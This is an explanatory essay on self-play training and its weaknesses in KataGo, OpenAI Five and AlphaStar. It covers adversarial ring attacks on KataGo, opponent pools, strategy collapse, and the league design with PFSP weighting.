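For this attack to appear in self-play, one copy of KataGo would have to sacrifice a small group, give up most of the board and spend a hundred moves enclosing a ring. But both copies use the same network, which rates the ring as safe and therefore evaluates the plan as losing at every step. The search gives the plan's moves few simulations, so the network learns to play them even less often. Rings are also rare in normal play, so the training data contains almost no examples of captured rings that could correct the error.

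A result from Tseng and colleagues supports this account. They trained an adversary that started from KataGo's own weights instead of random ones. Its win rate against KataGo stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point their other adversaries had clearly improved. It might have succeeded eventually, but starting with expert knowledge of Go did not help it find the flaw sooner, and may have hindered it.

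Self-play misses other rare positions. Early versions of KataGo misplayed the Flying Dagger, a notoriously complicated corner opening, until the developers added positions from it to the training games by hand. Tseng and colleagues trained their own Go program without those positions. Ryan Li, a professional player, chose the Flying Dagger against it, gained a large early lead and won. In a second game, Li agreed to avoid the opening, and the program won.

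An opponent pool would probably not have helped with the ring attack, because every old version in it would have come from the same self-play and none would have been trained to play the attack. KataGo's training lacked an opponent rewarded only for beating KataGo. AlphaStar's main exploiters fill roughly that role during training.

### A skill that was never there

Judged only by results, KataGo's weakness can look like forgetting, as if the early networks could defend themselves and later lost the skill. Wang and colleagues found that an adversary trained against the mid-2022 network did much worse against a very early version of KataGo. Tseng and colleagues found that two Go programs became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger through self-play training.

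The games suggest that early versions of KataGo sometimes survived the attack by accident. The team's Go expert examined sample games from different stages of the adversary's training, including an earlier form of the attack that also targeted large groups. The early KataGo didn't seem to judge these positions any better than later versions did. When it was far ahead, it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group. Stronger versions stopped making these moves and so lost that protection. This explanation rests on a few games from each stage, but it fits the rest of the evidence better than forgetting does.

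KataGo also does not have to become weaker against strong players to beat the adversary, since later KataGo networks beat the original adversary and still played at a superhuman level. The test given earlier for telling cycling from forgetting would therefore classify the fault as forgetting. But that test assumes that an earlier version had the skill, and there is no sign that any earlier version of KataGo did. This matters for the remedy because a program that has forgotten a skill can practise again on its old games, whereas KataGo's old games contained almost no examples of captured rings.

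### Three attempts at a repair

To supply the missing positions, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from ring positions in December 2022. The project later added rings that online players had found, as the research institute FAR AI explains in *Beyond the Board* (2024). By May 2023, the original adversary won only 6% of games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 when KataGo used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, and its win rate at 4,096 simulations rose to 47%.

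Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary that beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 simulations, again by capturing a ring. Another adversary won 91% of games at 512 simulations by inducing KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating positions then prevented KataGo from capturing back. Pelrine reproduced this second trick by hand when KataGo played without search, in a game recorded on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, but failed when KataGo used 256 and 512 simulations.

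KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to its training data in February 2024. Against the May 2024 network, the ring adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the other adversary won none of 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary, which used a larger, more elongated ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 simulations. Training it from an existing adversary took 293 additional GPU-days, compared with about 41,500 for the network it beat.

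A second approach was to alternate attack and defence. Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the original adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated the process for nine rounds. In each defence round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the latest adversary and the rest were self-play. Each new KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and all the earlier ones. The training window was large enough to keep the games from every previous round, which probably prevented forgetting. But the ninth adversary, trained after the last defence, still won 59% of games at 4,096 simulations.

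A new adversary, trained with about 5% of the defender's training computation and without playing the intermediate versions, won 81% of games at 512 simulations. It won only 4% at 4,096, so the defence had made some attacks much harder. The defence also made the network slightly weaker in ordinary play, by about 107 Elo points against the starting network.

The third attempt changed the network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program on a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of the best human players. In one position on an 11×11 board, it gave White an 80% chance of winning although Black was winning. When one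 stone was changed to break the ring, its estimate fell to 2%. The original adversary, which had never met this program, won 2.5% of games against it. Further training raised that to 78%, even when the program used far more search.

| Defence | Earlier adversary's win rate | New adversary's win rate at 65,536 simulations | New adversary's total training, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
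| Ring positions added, December 2023 network | 0% | 27% | 13% |
| More positions added, May 2024 network | 3% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few per cent | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer network | 2.5% | 78% | 467% |

The earlier adversaries faced less search than the new ones, so the gap between them is, if anything, understated. In the last row, the transformer program had trained for only 563 GPU-days. The adversary's total includes the much longer training of the original adversary, and adapting it took another 409 GPU-days. The result shows that changing the architecture doesn't remove the weakness, but it doesn't show that a well-trained transformer would take little compute to attack. Tseng and colleagues report that a network mixing convolutional and transformer layers, described in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), was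 more robust than a purely convolutional one but still vulnerable.

A human player can counter nearly all the ring attacks the same way, by capturing the small group inside before the ring is captured. The networks learned to handle the rings in their training data but not this general answer. Tseng and colleagues think that enough varied attacks might eventually teach it. The obstacle is the computation needed to find them, since the attacks in their nine rounds took 18 times as much as the defences.

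The newest network they attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo has since moved to larger networks, and the project announced another very strong one in April 2026. The 2024 results don't show how well the newer networks would resist an attack. Wins against the old adversaries would be weak evidence of safety, because the earlier repaired networks also beat old adversaries and then lost to new ones.

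### When a narrow weakness matters

Despite these losses, KataGo is still a strong Go player. People had used it since 2019 to practise against and to analyse their games, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. An opponent who plays normal Go will almost never build the ring by accident. For someone reviewing their own game, KataGo's strength in ordinary positions matters far more than its losses to the adversary, unless the game contains a ring.

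The weakness matters much more when opponents can choose their strategy specifically to beat KataGo. Strangers on a public server can read about the attack and practise it, and a bot's results against ordinary players don't show how well it will do against people who have done so.

These losses also matter for judging how close self-play has come to a Nash equilibrium, because exploitability counts every possible opponent, however rare or strange. On the scale used earlier for rock-paper-scissors, the adversary's results imply that the mid-2022 network's exploitability is at least about 0.95 with 4,096 simulations per move, nearly as bad as always choosing rock. With 10 million simulations it is still at least about 0.44, though that estimate comes from only 50 games.

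## OpenAI Five: old versions as opponents in a fifth of games

OpenAI Five learned without search to play a video game that hides most of the map from each side. It discarded its training games almost as soon as it had played them, so unlike AlphaGo Zero, it had no store of old games. To keep it from forgetting, OpenAI had it play a fifth of its training games against earlier versions of itself.

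### The game and the training run

Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five. Each player controls one character, a hero, and a team wins by destroying the Ancient, the main building in the enemy base. Each side also regularly receives creeps, weak computer-controlled soldiers that march towards the enemy base along three paths, or lanes. Heroes collect gold, mostly by killing things, and spend it on items that make them stronger. A team sees only the area around its own units and buildings. A game lasts about 45 minutes, during which OpenAI Five chose about 20,000 actions for each hero.

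*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a single training run that lasted from June 2018 to April 2019. Five copies of one network, with about 159 million weights, controlled the team's five heroes. The network could play 17 of the game's 117 heroes. It learned with PPO, the algorithm used in the wrestling experiment on forgetting, from a *shaped reward*, which gives credit for gold, kills and damaged buildings as well as for winning.

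Training worked well only with fresh data. When Berner and colleagues delayed the data by about eight versions of the network, or a few minutes, learning slowed significantly. Using data two or three times could halve the speed of learning. OpenAI Five therefore used most data about once, within a minute or two of generating it, so an old strategy stayed in the training data only if some opponent kept playing it.

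### Earlier pools of old opponents

Long before OpenAI Five, Rosin and Belew (1997) evolved game-playing programs through competition and introduced the *hall of fame*, which keeps good players from earlier generations. New players have to do well against these as well as against their current rivals. Rosin and Belew tested the idea in Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe, together with a new way of scoring players and a method for picking strong, varied test opponents. They concluded that the hall of fame encourages arms races, in which each side keeps improving in response to the other.

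Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, tested how far back a pool of past opponents should go. They trained simulated bodies, including a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid, to wrestle in a small ring. They drew each opponent at random from versions δv to v, where v is the latest version and δ ranges from 0 to 1. If v is 1,000, δ = 0.8 gives versions 800 to 1,000, δ = 0 gives the whole history, and δ = 1 gives only the latest version. They trained one agent at each of four settings (1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0) and had the four play one another.

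The agent that had met only the latest opponent did worst. Results also differed among the other settings, and the effect of very old opponents seemed to depend on the agent's body. Bansal and colleagues suggest this is because an untrained ant can still be a good opponent in a small ring, whereas an untrained humanoid can't stand up and loses within a few steps. An old version is useful only while it can still compete. Three of these researchers later worked on OpenAI Five, which used the results of its own games to estimate which old versions were still worth playing against.

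### How OpenAI Five chose its opponents

The latest version of OpenAI Five played against itself in 80% of training games and against a frozen past version from the pool in the other 20%. An appendix to the 2019 paper gives the rule for choosing the past version.

1. Every ten iterations of training, or 320 updates to the network's weights, the system adds a copy of the current version to the pool.
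2. Each copy has a quality score, q. A new copy starts with the highest score in the pool at the time.
3. For each pool game, the system draws a copy with a probability, p, proportional to e^q. If one copy's score is a point higher than another's, the system draws it about 2.7 times as often.
4. If the current version wins the game, the past version's score falls by η/(N·p), where N is the number of copies in the pool and η is 0.01. If the past version wins, no score changes.

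If the pool holds 100 versions with equal scores, each has a 0.01 probability of being selected. N·p is then 1, so a defeat lowers a version's score by 0.01 and its chance of selection by about 1%. The table shows three of the 100 versions over 1,000 pool games after the scores have drifted apart, with selection probabilities held fixed.

| Chance of selection, p | Expected games in 1,000 | Fall in score per defeat | Expected total fall if it always loses | Expected total fall if it loses half its games |
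|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 40 | 0.0025 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The last two columns are the same for all three versions. If the current version beats a given past version with probability w, the expected fall in that past version's score per pool game is

p × w × η/(N·p) = η·w/N

Dividing by p offsets how often the system draws each version, so a version drawn 40 times as often loses a fortieth as much score for each defeat. If every defeat lowered the score by the same amount, frequently drawn opponents would lose score quickly just because they played more, and rarely drawn ones would hardly change. With the division, the scores of two versions drift apart only if the current version beats one of them more often than the other.

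Small differences in score add up over many games. Suppose the pool holds 100 versions, and the current version beats one opponent 95% of the time and another 50% of the time. If the two opponents start with equal scores, their scores should differ by about 0.45 points after 10,000 pool games, so the system draws the harder opponent 1.6 times as often. After 100,000 games the gap is 4.5 points and the ratio is about 90. AlphaStar's prioritised fictitious self-play also favours useful opponents, but calculates the selection probabilities differently.

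### What the spread of the pool reveals

When the network improves fast, it soon beats all but its most recent versions, so the probability of choosing a version as an opponent drops steeply with its age. When progress is slow, much older versions can still win games, and the system spreads its choices more widely. Berner and colleagues plot these probabilities at several points early in training. The later curves cover many more past versions, and the researchers interpret this as a sign that improvement slows after a warm-up period.

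The spread may also widen because the pool grows. The expected fall in a version's score per pool game is η·w/N, so scores move more slowly in a larger pool. With 1,000 versions instead of 100, the gap of 0.45 points in the example above would be 0.045. Opponent choices will therefore tend to spread over more versions as the pool grows, even if the network improves at a constant rate. The spread is a rough indicator of progress, but comparing an early curve with a late one requires some correction for pool size.

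The scores are also slow to reflect forgetting, because they never rise. Suppose an old version's score has fallen five points below the others in a pool of 100, and the network then forgets how to beat it. The old version now wins whenever it plays, but it is still chosen less than 1% as often as each of the others. It will be chosen more often only as the other scores fall. If the network beats those other versions half the time and the pool stops growing, their scores will take about 100,000 pool games to fall five points.

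OpenAI Five could close that gap quickly at first. OpenAI reported that training averaged 250 years of play per day, or nearly three million 45-minute games. With a fifth of games played against the pool, 100,000 pool games would take about four hours. But the run lasted more than 220,000 iterations and kept its whole history, which would bring the pool to about 22,000 versions. At that size, closing the same gap would take over five weeks.

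### The fear of strategy collapse

When OpenAI (2018) first announced the 80/20 split, it said the purpose was to avoid "strategy collapse". Berner and colleagues later explained that this happens when an agent forgets how to play against a wide variety of opponents, because beating its immediate predecessor takes only a narrow set of strategies. This matches forgetting as the term is used here, but for background they refer to the 2019 paper by Balduzzi and colleagues on cyclic games, so they seem to have had both forgetting and cycling in mind.

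Games against the pool are better suited to preventing forgetting than to preventing cycling. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a learner plays 80% of its games against the current version, which always plays paper, and the rest against old versions. If a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, scissors gains an average of 0.8 points per game from the current version. Even if every old version plays rock, scissors loses only 0.2 to them, for a net gain of 0.6, more than any other move gains. A program that always switches to the best response would therefore keep cycling whatever the pool contained. But it would still meet old strategies in a fifth of its games, and that practice makes a neural network less likely to forget how to beat them.

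Fictitious self-play relies more on past versions than OpenAI Five did, because the learner trains only against a mixture of them. Berner and colleagues describe their method as similar in spirit to fictitious play, but they used the latest network rather than an average of all versions, so Robinson's theorem does not apply to it.

The paper reports no experiment that varied the 20% share, so its contribution is unknown. Berner and colleagues ran small-scale comparisons of batch size, stale data, exploration settings, the number of heroes and other factors, but the standard set-up for these comparisons included 20% of games against past versions. They acknowledge that they fixed many details for historical reasons or after preliminary tests, because the full system was too expensive to run repeatedly.

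OpenAI's regular tests would not have caught every kind of forgetting either. They used TrueSkill, a rating system that, like Elo, gives each player a single number. Each new version played against a set of 83 reference agents, mostly from OpenAI Five's own history, but the system tried to avoid opponents more than ten points away in skill. This saves computation, because one-sided games add little information about a rating. As a result, though, a strong version would seldom have met a much weaker old one that it had forgotten how to beat. However, OpenAI reported that the April 2019 version won 99.9% of games against the August 2018 version, which rules out pure cycling.

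An old version in the pool could become weaker than it was when the network first learned to beat it. OpenAI changed the network or the game more than a dozen times during the run, using a technique it called surgery to adapt the trained network to a new structure so that training could continue. It had to convert all the stored opponents in the same way. If a conversion damaged them, they would play worse for the rest of the run because they were frozen. They also had to play new releases of Dota 2 that they had not trained on.

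### Other sources of variety

OpenAI varied the training games in other ways besides using a pool of opponents. The system drew both teams at random from 17 heroes, which allow 4,900,896 different pairings of teams. The network therefore could not rely on a plan that worked for only one line-up, even when it played itself. The system also randomised the heroes' starting gold, experience, speed and strength, and altered the fixed lists of items they bought.

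OpenAI began randomising because self-play alone had not been enough. In March 2017, an early agent for one-against-one games beat scripted programs but played badly against people. It started to beat people after OpenAI randomised properties such as health and speed in training. Later, a human tester found a way to beat the improved bot consistently, but began to lose after OpenAI increased the randomisation. These observations link randomisation to better results against people, although much else in the project was changing at the time, and there are no comparable observations for the opponent pool.

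OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes another problem with the one-against-one bot, which further self-play did solve. About three hours before a match against a leading professional, OpenAI tested a new version and found that it lost a lot of health at the start of each game. The engineers considered going back to an earlier version, but then saw that the bot was baiting its opponents into attacking, which worked against other copies of itself. For that match, they had an older version play the opening. With more training, the bot learned to counter the bait. A network trained without a pool of old versions could later forget such a counter, just as the chess program could forget how to answer its reckless opening attack.

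One of the other safeguards turned out to matter less than OpenAI had expected. The agents had got into the habit of moving as a group of five in a single lane, giving up the gold in the other two. OpenAI therefore assigned each hero to certain lanes at random and penalised it for leaving them. When Berner and colleagues later compared training with and without these assignments, they found little benefit. The opponent pool also seems a sensible answer to a real problem, and it too might help less than expected. But the lane comparison covered only early training, and a similarly short test of the pool might miss forgetting that takes months to develop.

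### Professionals, the public and a second run

OpenAI Five lost four of its five games against Team Secret, paiN Gaming and a team called Chinese Legends in August 2018. Berner and colleagues list twelve games against professional teams from October onward, and OpenAI Five won them all. The last two, which lasted 38 and 21 minutes, gave it a 2–0 win over OG, the reigning world champions, in a best-of-three match on 13 April 2019.

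Two games show little about whether an opponent with time to experiment could find a weakness. OpenAI had learned this at a 2017 tournament, where visitors played more than 1,000 games against its one-against-one bot and found three repeatable ways to win. One was to lure the bot's creeps into chasing the player around the map until the bot's tower fell without their help.

OpenAI therefore opened OpenAI Five to the public from 18 to 21 April 2019, in an event called the Arena. OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. It won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%, and lost 42, to 29 different teams. OpenAI's count of wins includes 3,140 games that players abandoned, some of them straight after the heroes had been chosen. Most of these players were probably losing, but some left for technical or personal reasons. Without the abandoned games, the record is 4,075 wins and 42 losses,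 a win rate of 99.0%.

Over two months in mid-2019, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final version of the code. Rerun used about a fifth as much computation as the original and ended up winning over 98% of games against it. On the scale used earlier for rock-paper-scissors, the original's exploitability was therefore at least 0.96, similar to KataGo's against its adversary. But Rerun had trained by ordinary self-play and had never been rewarded for beating the original in particular, so it most likely won because it was the better player. Berner and colleagues think that repeated surgery left the original stuck at a lower level. Damaged opponents in its pool could be part of the reason.

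Rerun also played 20% of its training games against past versions, so we can't infer the value of the pool from its success. But that success does show that OpenAI Five was far from an equilibrium, even though it had beaten the world champions.

### How the winning teams did it

Humans first won after 459 games, six hours into the Arena, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. The winners were Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. Only four teams won twice in a row, but one of them won ten games.

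ONE Esports describes how the players achieved that ten-game streak. They avoided team fights and used split-pushing, which meant advancing along lanes where OpenAI Five had no heroes, attacking buildings and leaving before its heroes arrived. They also killed OpenAI Five's creeps before these could reach the human base. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when the attackers have no creeps nearby, so OpenAI Five had difficulty finishing the game. The players escaped ambushes by using invisibility, which OpenAI Five handled badly. Once they had exposed the Ancient, they destroyed it quickly with items bought for damaging buildings, and OpenAI Five was slow to defend it.

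Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, described the winning teams similarly. Sputnik's *OpenAI's Dota 2 Video Game Bots Can Beat Top Players* (2019) quotes him as saying that they built up resources gradually and made sure to "never engage Five in a fair fight". He added that some of the weaknesses they exploited came from the few parts of the program that followed hand-written rules. For instance, OpenAI Five bought its items from a fixed list, and a script controlled the courier that delivered them. More self-play could not have changed those rules, whoever the opponents were. But Brockman thought the network could still learn to handle invisible heroes.

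The team that worked out the method could clearly repeat it, since ten wins in a row against an opponent that beat almost everyone else can't be luck. It helped that OpenAI Five was not learning during the event. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that every team faced the same version, so players could repeat whatever had worked. They also shared what they learned on Reddit and Discord.

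Even so, the method did not spread widely. According to GamesBeat, teams with at least one win won only 24% of their games. The 115 players who beat OpenAI Five had an average rating of 6,500, and most held the game's highest rank. Brockman said nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-written bots. People seem to have needed great skill at Dota 2 to beat OpenAI Five, unlike the adversary that beat KataGo while playing like a novice.

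That doesn't make OpenAI Five more robust than KataGo. People had played KataGo for years before a program trained specifically to beat it found the ring attack. The Arena lasted four days, and players can try only a few strategies in that time, mostly ones that already make sense to them. OpenAI has not reported training an adversary against a frozen OpenAI Five.

The opponent pool was probably of little use against split-pushing. Berner and colleagues say that early versions of OpenAI Five favoured large group fights and fell far behind if the other team avoided them. Later versions learned to hold back and collect gold when they were losing, but they still relied heavily on group fights. The old versions in the pool would have shared this preference, the oldest most strongly. Practice against them could preserve the network's ability to counter aggressive teams, but it could not provide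 many games against patient human teams that refused to fight. Training seems to have only partly developed the skill of handling split-pushing, rather than developing it fully and then losing it.

In a public Q&A during the Arena, an OpenAI developer said that OpenAI Five had learned to counter the strategies it had developed itself in training. If so, its robustness depended on how many different strategies it had developed, and on whether the random heroes and items led it to enough new ones.

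### The shaped reward and the 128 numbers

OpenAI Five's reward for winning was 5 points per hero. Destroying a barracks, an important building near the Ancient, was worth 6 points, and each unit of gold was worth 0.006. A hero that died lost 1 point. The system subtracted the opposing team's average reward, so one side could gain only at the other's expense. It also reduced everything except the reward for winning by 40% for every ten minutes of play, because heroes become much more powerful late in the game and would otherwise collect most of their reward then. After 30 minutes, a barracks was worth about 1.3 points, while a win was still worth 5.

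A setting called *team spirit* determined how much of each hero's reward went to its teammates. At 0, each hero kept everything it earned, and at 1, the team shared all rewards equally. If one hero earns a point and the others earn nothing, a team spirit of 0.3 gives that hero 0.76 points and each teammate 0.06. OpenAI raised the setting during training, since individual rewards made it easier for heroes to learn basic skills at the start.

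The extra rewards made learning much faster. When OpenAI rewarded the one-against-one bot only for winning or losing, the bot took about ten times as long to train and reached only semi-professional level. In a small-scale test of the five-player game, an agent rewarded the same way learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, but it needed far more games than an agent that also received the extra rewards.

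While investigating a failed surgery, a member of the team found evidence that the shaped reward and the chance of winning could diverge. OpenAI had once tried choosing the team spirit at random for each game, and had given the network a list of 128 learned numbers to represent each possible value. It soon dropped the experiment, but parts of a network were hard to remove by surgery, so it left one of the lists in place as a permanent input. These 128 numbers no longer carried any information about the game. In effect, they only added a constant to the next layer of the network, which that layer could have learned by itself.

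When the team member replaced all 128 numbers, which had seemed to do nothing, with zero, the network won about 55% of games against its unaltered version, a gain of about 35 Elo points. Changing the numbers in other random directions always made the network worse. Berner and colleagues don't know why zero was special. Their explanation for why months of training had not produced the improvement is that the shaped reward stayed about the same. PPO adjusts the network only towards more reward, so it had little tendency to move the numbers towards zero, even though doing so won more games.

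By contrast, the system adjusted the scores in the opponent pool only according to who won, regardless of gold and buildings. It therefore chose old opponents by one measure and trained the network against them by another, which matters when asking what the training actually optimized.

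## AlphaStar: a league of agents with different jobs

The old opponents in OpenAI Five's pool all came from a single line of training and relied on group fights. DeepMind tried to get more variety by training AlphaStar in a *league*, a population of learning agents and frozen past players with rules for who plays whom. In the final version of the league, nine of the twelve learning agents were trained only to find ways to beat the rest.

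### The game

StarCraft II is a war game that professionals play one against one. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, which gather resources for buildings, armies and research. A player who loses every building loses the game. Both players act continuously rather than in turns, and a game takes around ten minutes and thousands of actions. Each player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and call for different strategies. Players see only what is near their own units and buildings, so they have to send scouts to learn what the opponent is preparing. Scouting matters because strategies counter one another. Among Protoss units, Immortals are strong against Stalkers, Stalkers can shoot down Void Rays, and Void Rays can attack Immortals from the air, where Immortals cannot hit them. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (January 2019), the blog post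 that announced the program, compares the game to rock-paper-scissors because no single strategy is best.

### The league of December 2018

The first public version of AlphaStar played only Protoss against Protoss, on one map. DeepMind first trained a network to imitate human players from recorded games, and it beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time. DeepMind started the league from this network. New competitors branched off from existing ones and kept learning, while the originals stayed in the league as frozen opponents. The league ran for 14 days, during which each agent played up to 200 years of StarCraft.

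Each learning agent had its own objective. One might have to beat a particular competitor, while another might have to beat a range of competitors and also build more of a certain unit. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, gave the example of an agent that earned 1 point for a win, but 2 if it had also built at least one Disruptor, a Protoss unit with an explosive attack. If a loss counts as 0, an agent that builds Disruptors in every game and wins 60% of them averages 1.2 points per game, more than it would get by winning every game without them. Such an agent may end up playing less well, but it gives the rest of the league practice against Disruptors. DeepMind adjusted the objectives during training.

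DeepMind chose agents for the matches by sampling from the Nash equilibrium mixture of the league's members. Irpan notes that DeepMind used a different agent in every game. On 12 December 2018, AlphaStar won 5–0 against TLO, a professional Zerg player who had to play Protoss. A week later, after further training, it beat MaNa, one of the world's strongest Protoss players, also 5–0.

AlphaStar's speed probably explains part of this result. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) measured both sides' speed in five-second bursts. During battles, professionals mostly peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute. AlphaStar reached almost 500 or more in each of its wins against MaNa, and it never misclicked. MaNa also played each agent only once, so he couldn't study his opponent. He said afterwards that his lack of information had been AlphaStar's biggest advantage.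 Ten wins under these conditions are good evidence that the agents were skilled, but not that they were hard to exploit.

### How MaNa won the follow-up game

On 24 January 2019, MaNa played one more game, this time live and against a new prototype. The prototype had to move a camera around, as people do, whereas the earlier agents had received information about all visible units across the map at once.

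AlphaStar took an early lead and set off for MaNa's base with a large army. According to The Escapist, MaNa then flew a couple of units into AlphaStar's base, and the whole army turned back to deal with them, although they posed no serious threat. The units travelled in a Warp Prism, a flying transport that could leave when the army arrived and return once it had gone, so AlphaStar kept moving its army back and forth across the map. Meanwhile MaNa built enough Immortals to overpower AlphaStar's Stalkers. A Phoenix, a fast flying unit that attacks other flying units, could have chased the transport away. This agent never built one, although other agents in the league often did.

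Korzekwa considers three explanations: the agent couldn't cope with the camera, it had trained for only half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December, or all the agents had such flaws and MaNa needed a few games to find one. He favours the first two, partly because the prototype seemed worse than its predecessors at handling events on opposite sides of the map. However, DeepMind found that agents with the camera became almost as strong as agents without it, based on ratings from games within the league. If few league members made raids like MaNa's, training would have done little to teach the agents how to respond, and their ratings would not have revealed the weakness. One game isn't enough to decide between the explanations, but the third seems at least as plausible as the others, given that KataGo's ring weakness went unnoticed for years.

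### Main agents and exploiters

DeepMind then rebuilt the league. Wells's article *DeepMind, A.I. firm behind AlphaGo, has just conquered another classic game* quotes the company as saying that the earlier work had "stitched together agents produced by a variety of methods and algorithms". The new league ran automatically from start to finish, and all its agents started by imitating human play. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the resulting system, which played all three races, saw the game through a camera view and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds.

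A second DeepMind blog post, also called *AlphaStar* and published in October 2019, explains the reasoning behind the design. Fictitious self-play had not produced strong enough agents. The post compares the new league to a person who improves by asking friends to practise particular strategies against them. The friends don't need to be good at the game in general, as long as they expose a flaw in the person's play.

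The league had twelve learning agents of three types. Three *main agents*, one per race, trained to beat everyone, and DeepMind used them as its final agents. Three *main exploiters*, also one per race, trained only to beat the main agents. Six *league exploiters*, two per race, trained to find strategies that beat the whole league. Each learning agent had 32 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days, so three-quarters of the chips went to agents that DeepMind did not intend to use as final agents. The system periodically saved a frozen copy of each learning agent as a new player, which produced almost 900 players in all.

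| Type | Opponents | When the system adds a frozen copy to the league | When the learner restarts from the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players, by PFSP; 15% forgotten past main agents and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or their past versions if the current ones are too strong | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
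| League exploiter | All past players, by PFSP | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | With a 25% chance after each copy |

A step here is one decision by an agent. Each learner processed about 50,000 steps per second, so at that rate two billion steps take 11 hours. With almost 900 players in total, each learner produced a new player about every 14 hours on average.

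Vinyals and colleagues call the 35% share self-play, but it includes games between main agents of different races, which are separate networks. In these games, a main agent usually faces opponents about as strong as itself. The 50% share draws opponents from every agent ever saved in the league, including the exploiters.

The remaining 15% of a main agent's games are against old main players it can no longer beat and past main exploiters whose strategies still work against it. If there are no such opponents, these games are used for self-play instead, which raises self-play's share to 50%.

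DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, part of another group's open-source rebuild of the league, shows how such a check can work. The code first checks past main exploiters. At the setting that a comment in the code implies, it picks one of them if the main agent wins less than 30% of its games against any of them. Otherwise it checks the main agent's own past versions and picks one if the agent wins less than 70% of its games against any of them.

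The 70% limit can make progress look like forgetting. Suppose the current agent beats four of its past versions, from oldest to newest, in 40%, 90%, 70% and 50% of games. The 50% is normal, because the newest copy is nearly identical to the current agent. Only the 40% against the oldest version suggests the agent has lost something. The code includes a function that would ignore a run of recent versions if win rates against them fall steadily toward the newest, but the developers have switched it off. Without it, a fresh copy counts as forgotten, so some of the games meant to repair lost skills are almost ordinary self-play.

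A main exploiter with less than a 20% chance of beating the current main agents can train against their earlier versions, which are easier opponents. The paper doesn't make clear whether this happens in only half of such cases. In DI-engine, it depends only on the win rate. Either way, the procedure resembles the training of KataGo's adversary.

### How PFSP chooses opponents

In a league of several hundred players, the uniform choice of fictitious self-play wastes many games on opponents that the learner beats almost every time. Prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP) goes by the learner's results instead. If x_B is the learner's probability of beating player B, the chance of choosing B is

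P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C)

where the sum runs over every candidate C. The function f turns a win rate into a weight, and Vinyals and colleagues use two versions of it:

f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p

f_var(x) = x(1 − x)

The first gives more weight to opponents that beat the learner more often, and the positive number p sets how strong this effect is. The second gives the most weight to opponents that the learner beats half the time, and none to those it always or never beats.

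Suppose a learner has three possible opponents and beats them in 95%, 60% and 20% of games. With p = 2, the value DI-engine uses, f_hard gives them weights of 0.05² = 0.0025, 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.8² = 0.64. These add up to 0.8025, so the hardest opponent gets 0.64/0.8025, or about 80%, of the games.

| Learner's win rate | Share of games under FSP | Share under (1 − x)² | Share under x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
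| 95% | 33% | 0.3% | 11% |
| 60% | 33% | 20% | 54% |
| 20% | 33% | 80% | 36% |
| Average over the games played | 58% | 28% | 49% |

The last row gives the learner's win rate in the games each rule would choose. Under f_hard, the learner loses nearly three-quarters of them. Raising p gives the hardest opponent a larger share of the games, from 64% at p = 1 to 99.9% at p = 10. As p approaches 0, the shares become equal, as in fictitious self-play.

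Vinyals and colleagues use f_hard by default because they want a main agent to beat everyone in the league, not just to do well on average. They interpret it as a smooth approximation to max–min optimisation, which means making the worst result as good as possible. Suppose one strategy wins 90% of games against each of nine opponents but only 10% against a tenth, while another wins 70% against all ten. Fictitious self-play favours the first strategy because its average is higher, 82% against 70%. Under f_hard with p = 2, however, a learner using the first strategy plays 90% of its games against the tenth opponent and wins only 18% overall. Switching to the second strategy would raise that to 70%.

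Training against opponents in f_hard's proportions pushes the learner to reduce the sum of its loss rates, each raised to the power p + 1, because the derivative of (1 − x)^(p+1) is proportional to (1 − x)^p. With p = 2, the loss rates are cubed, so losing 80% of games to one opponent counts 64 times as much as losing 20% to another. As p grows, the learner's worst result against any league player comes to outweigh all the others, but a strategy that no league player uses has no weight.

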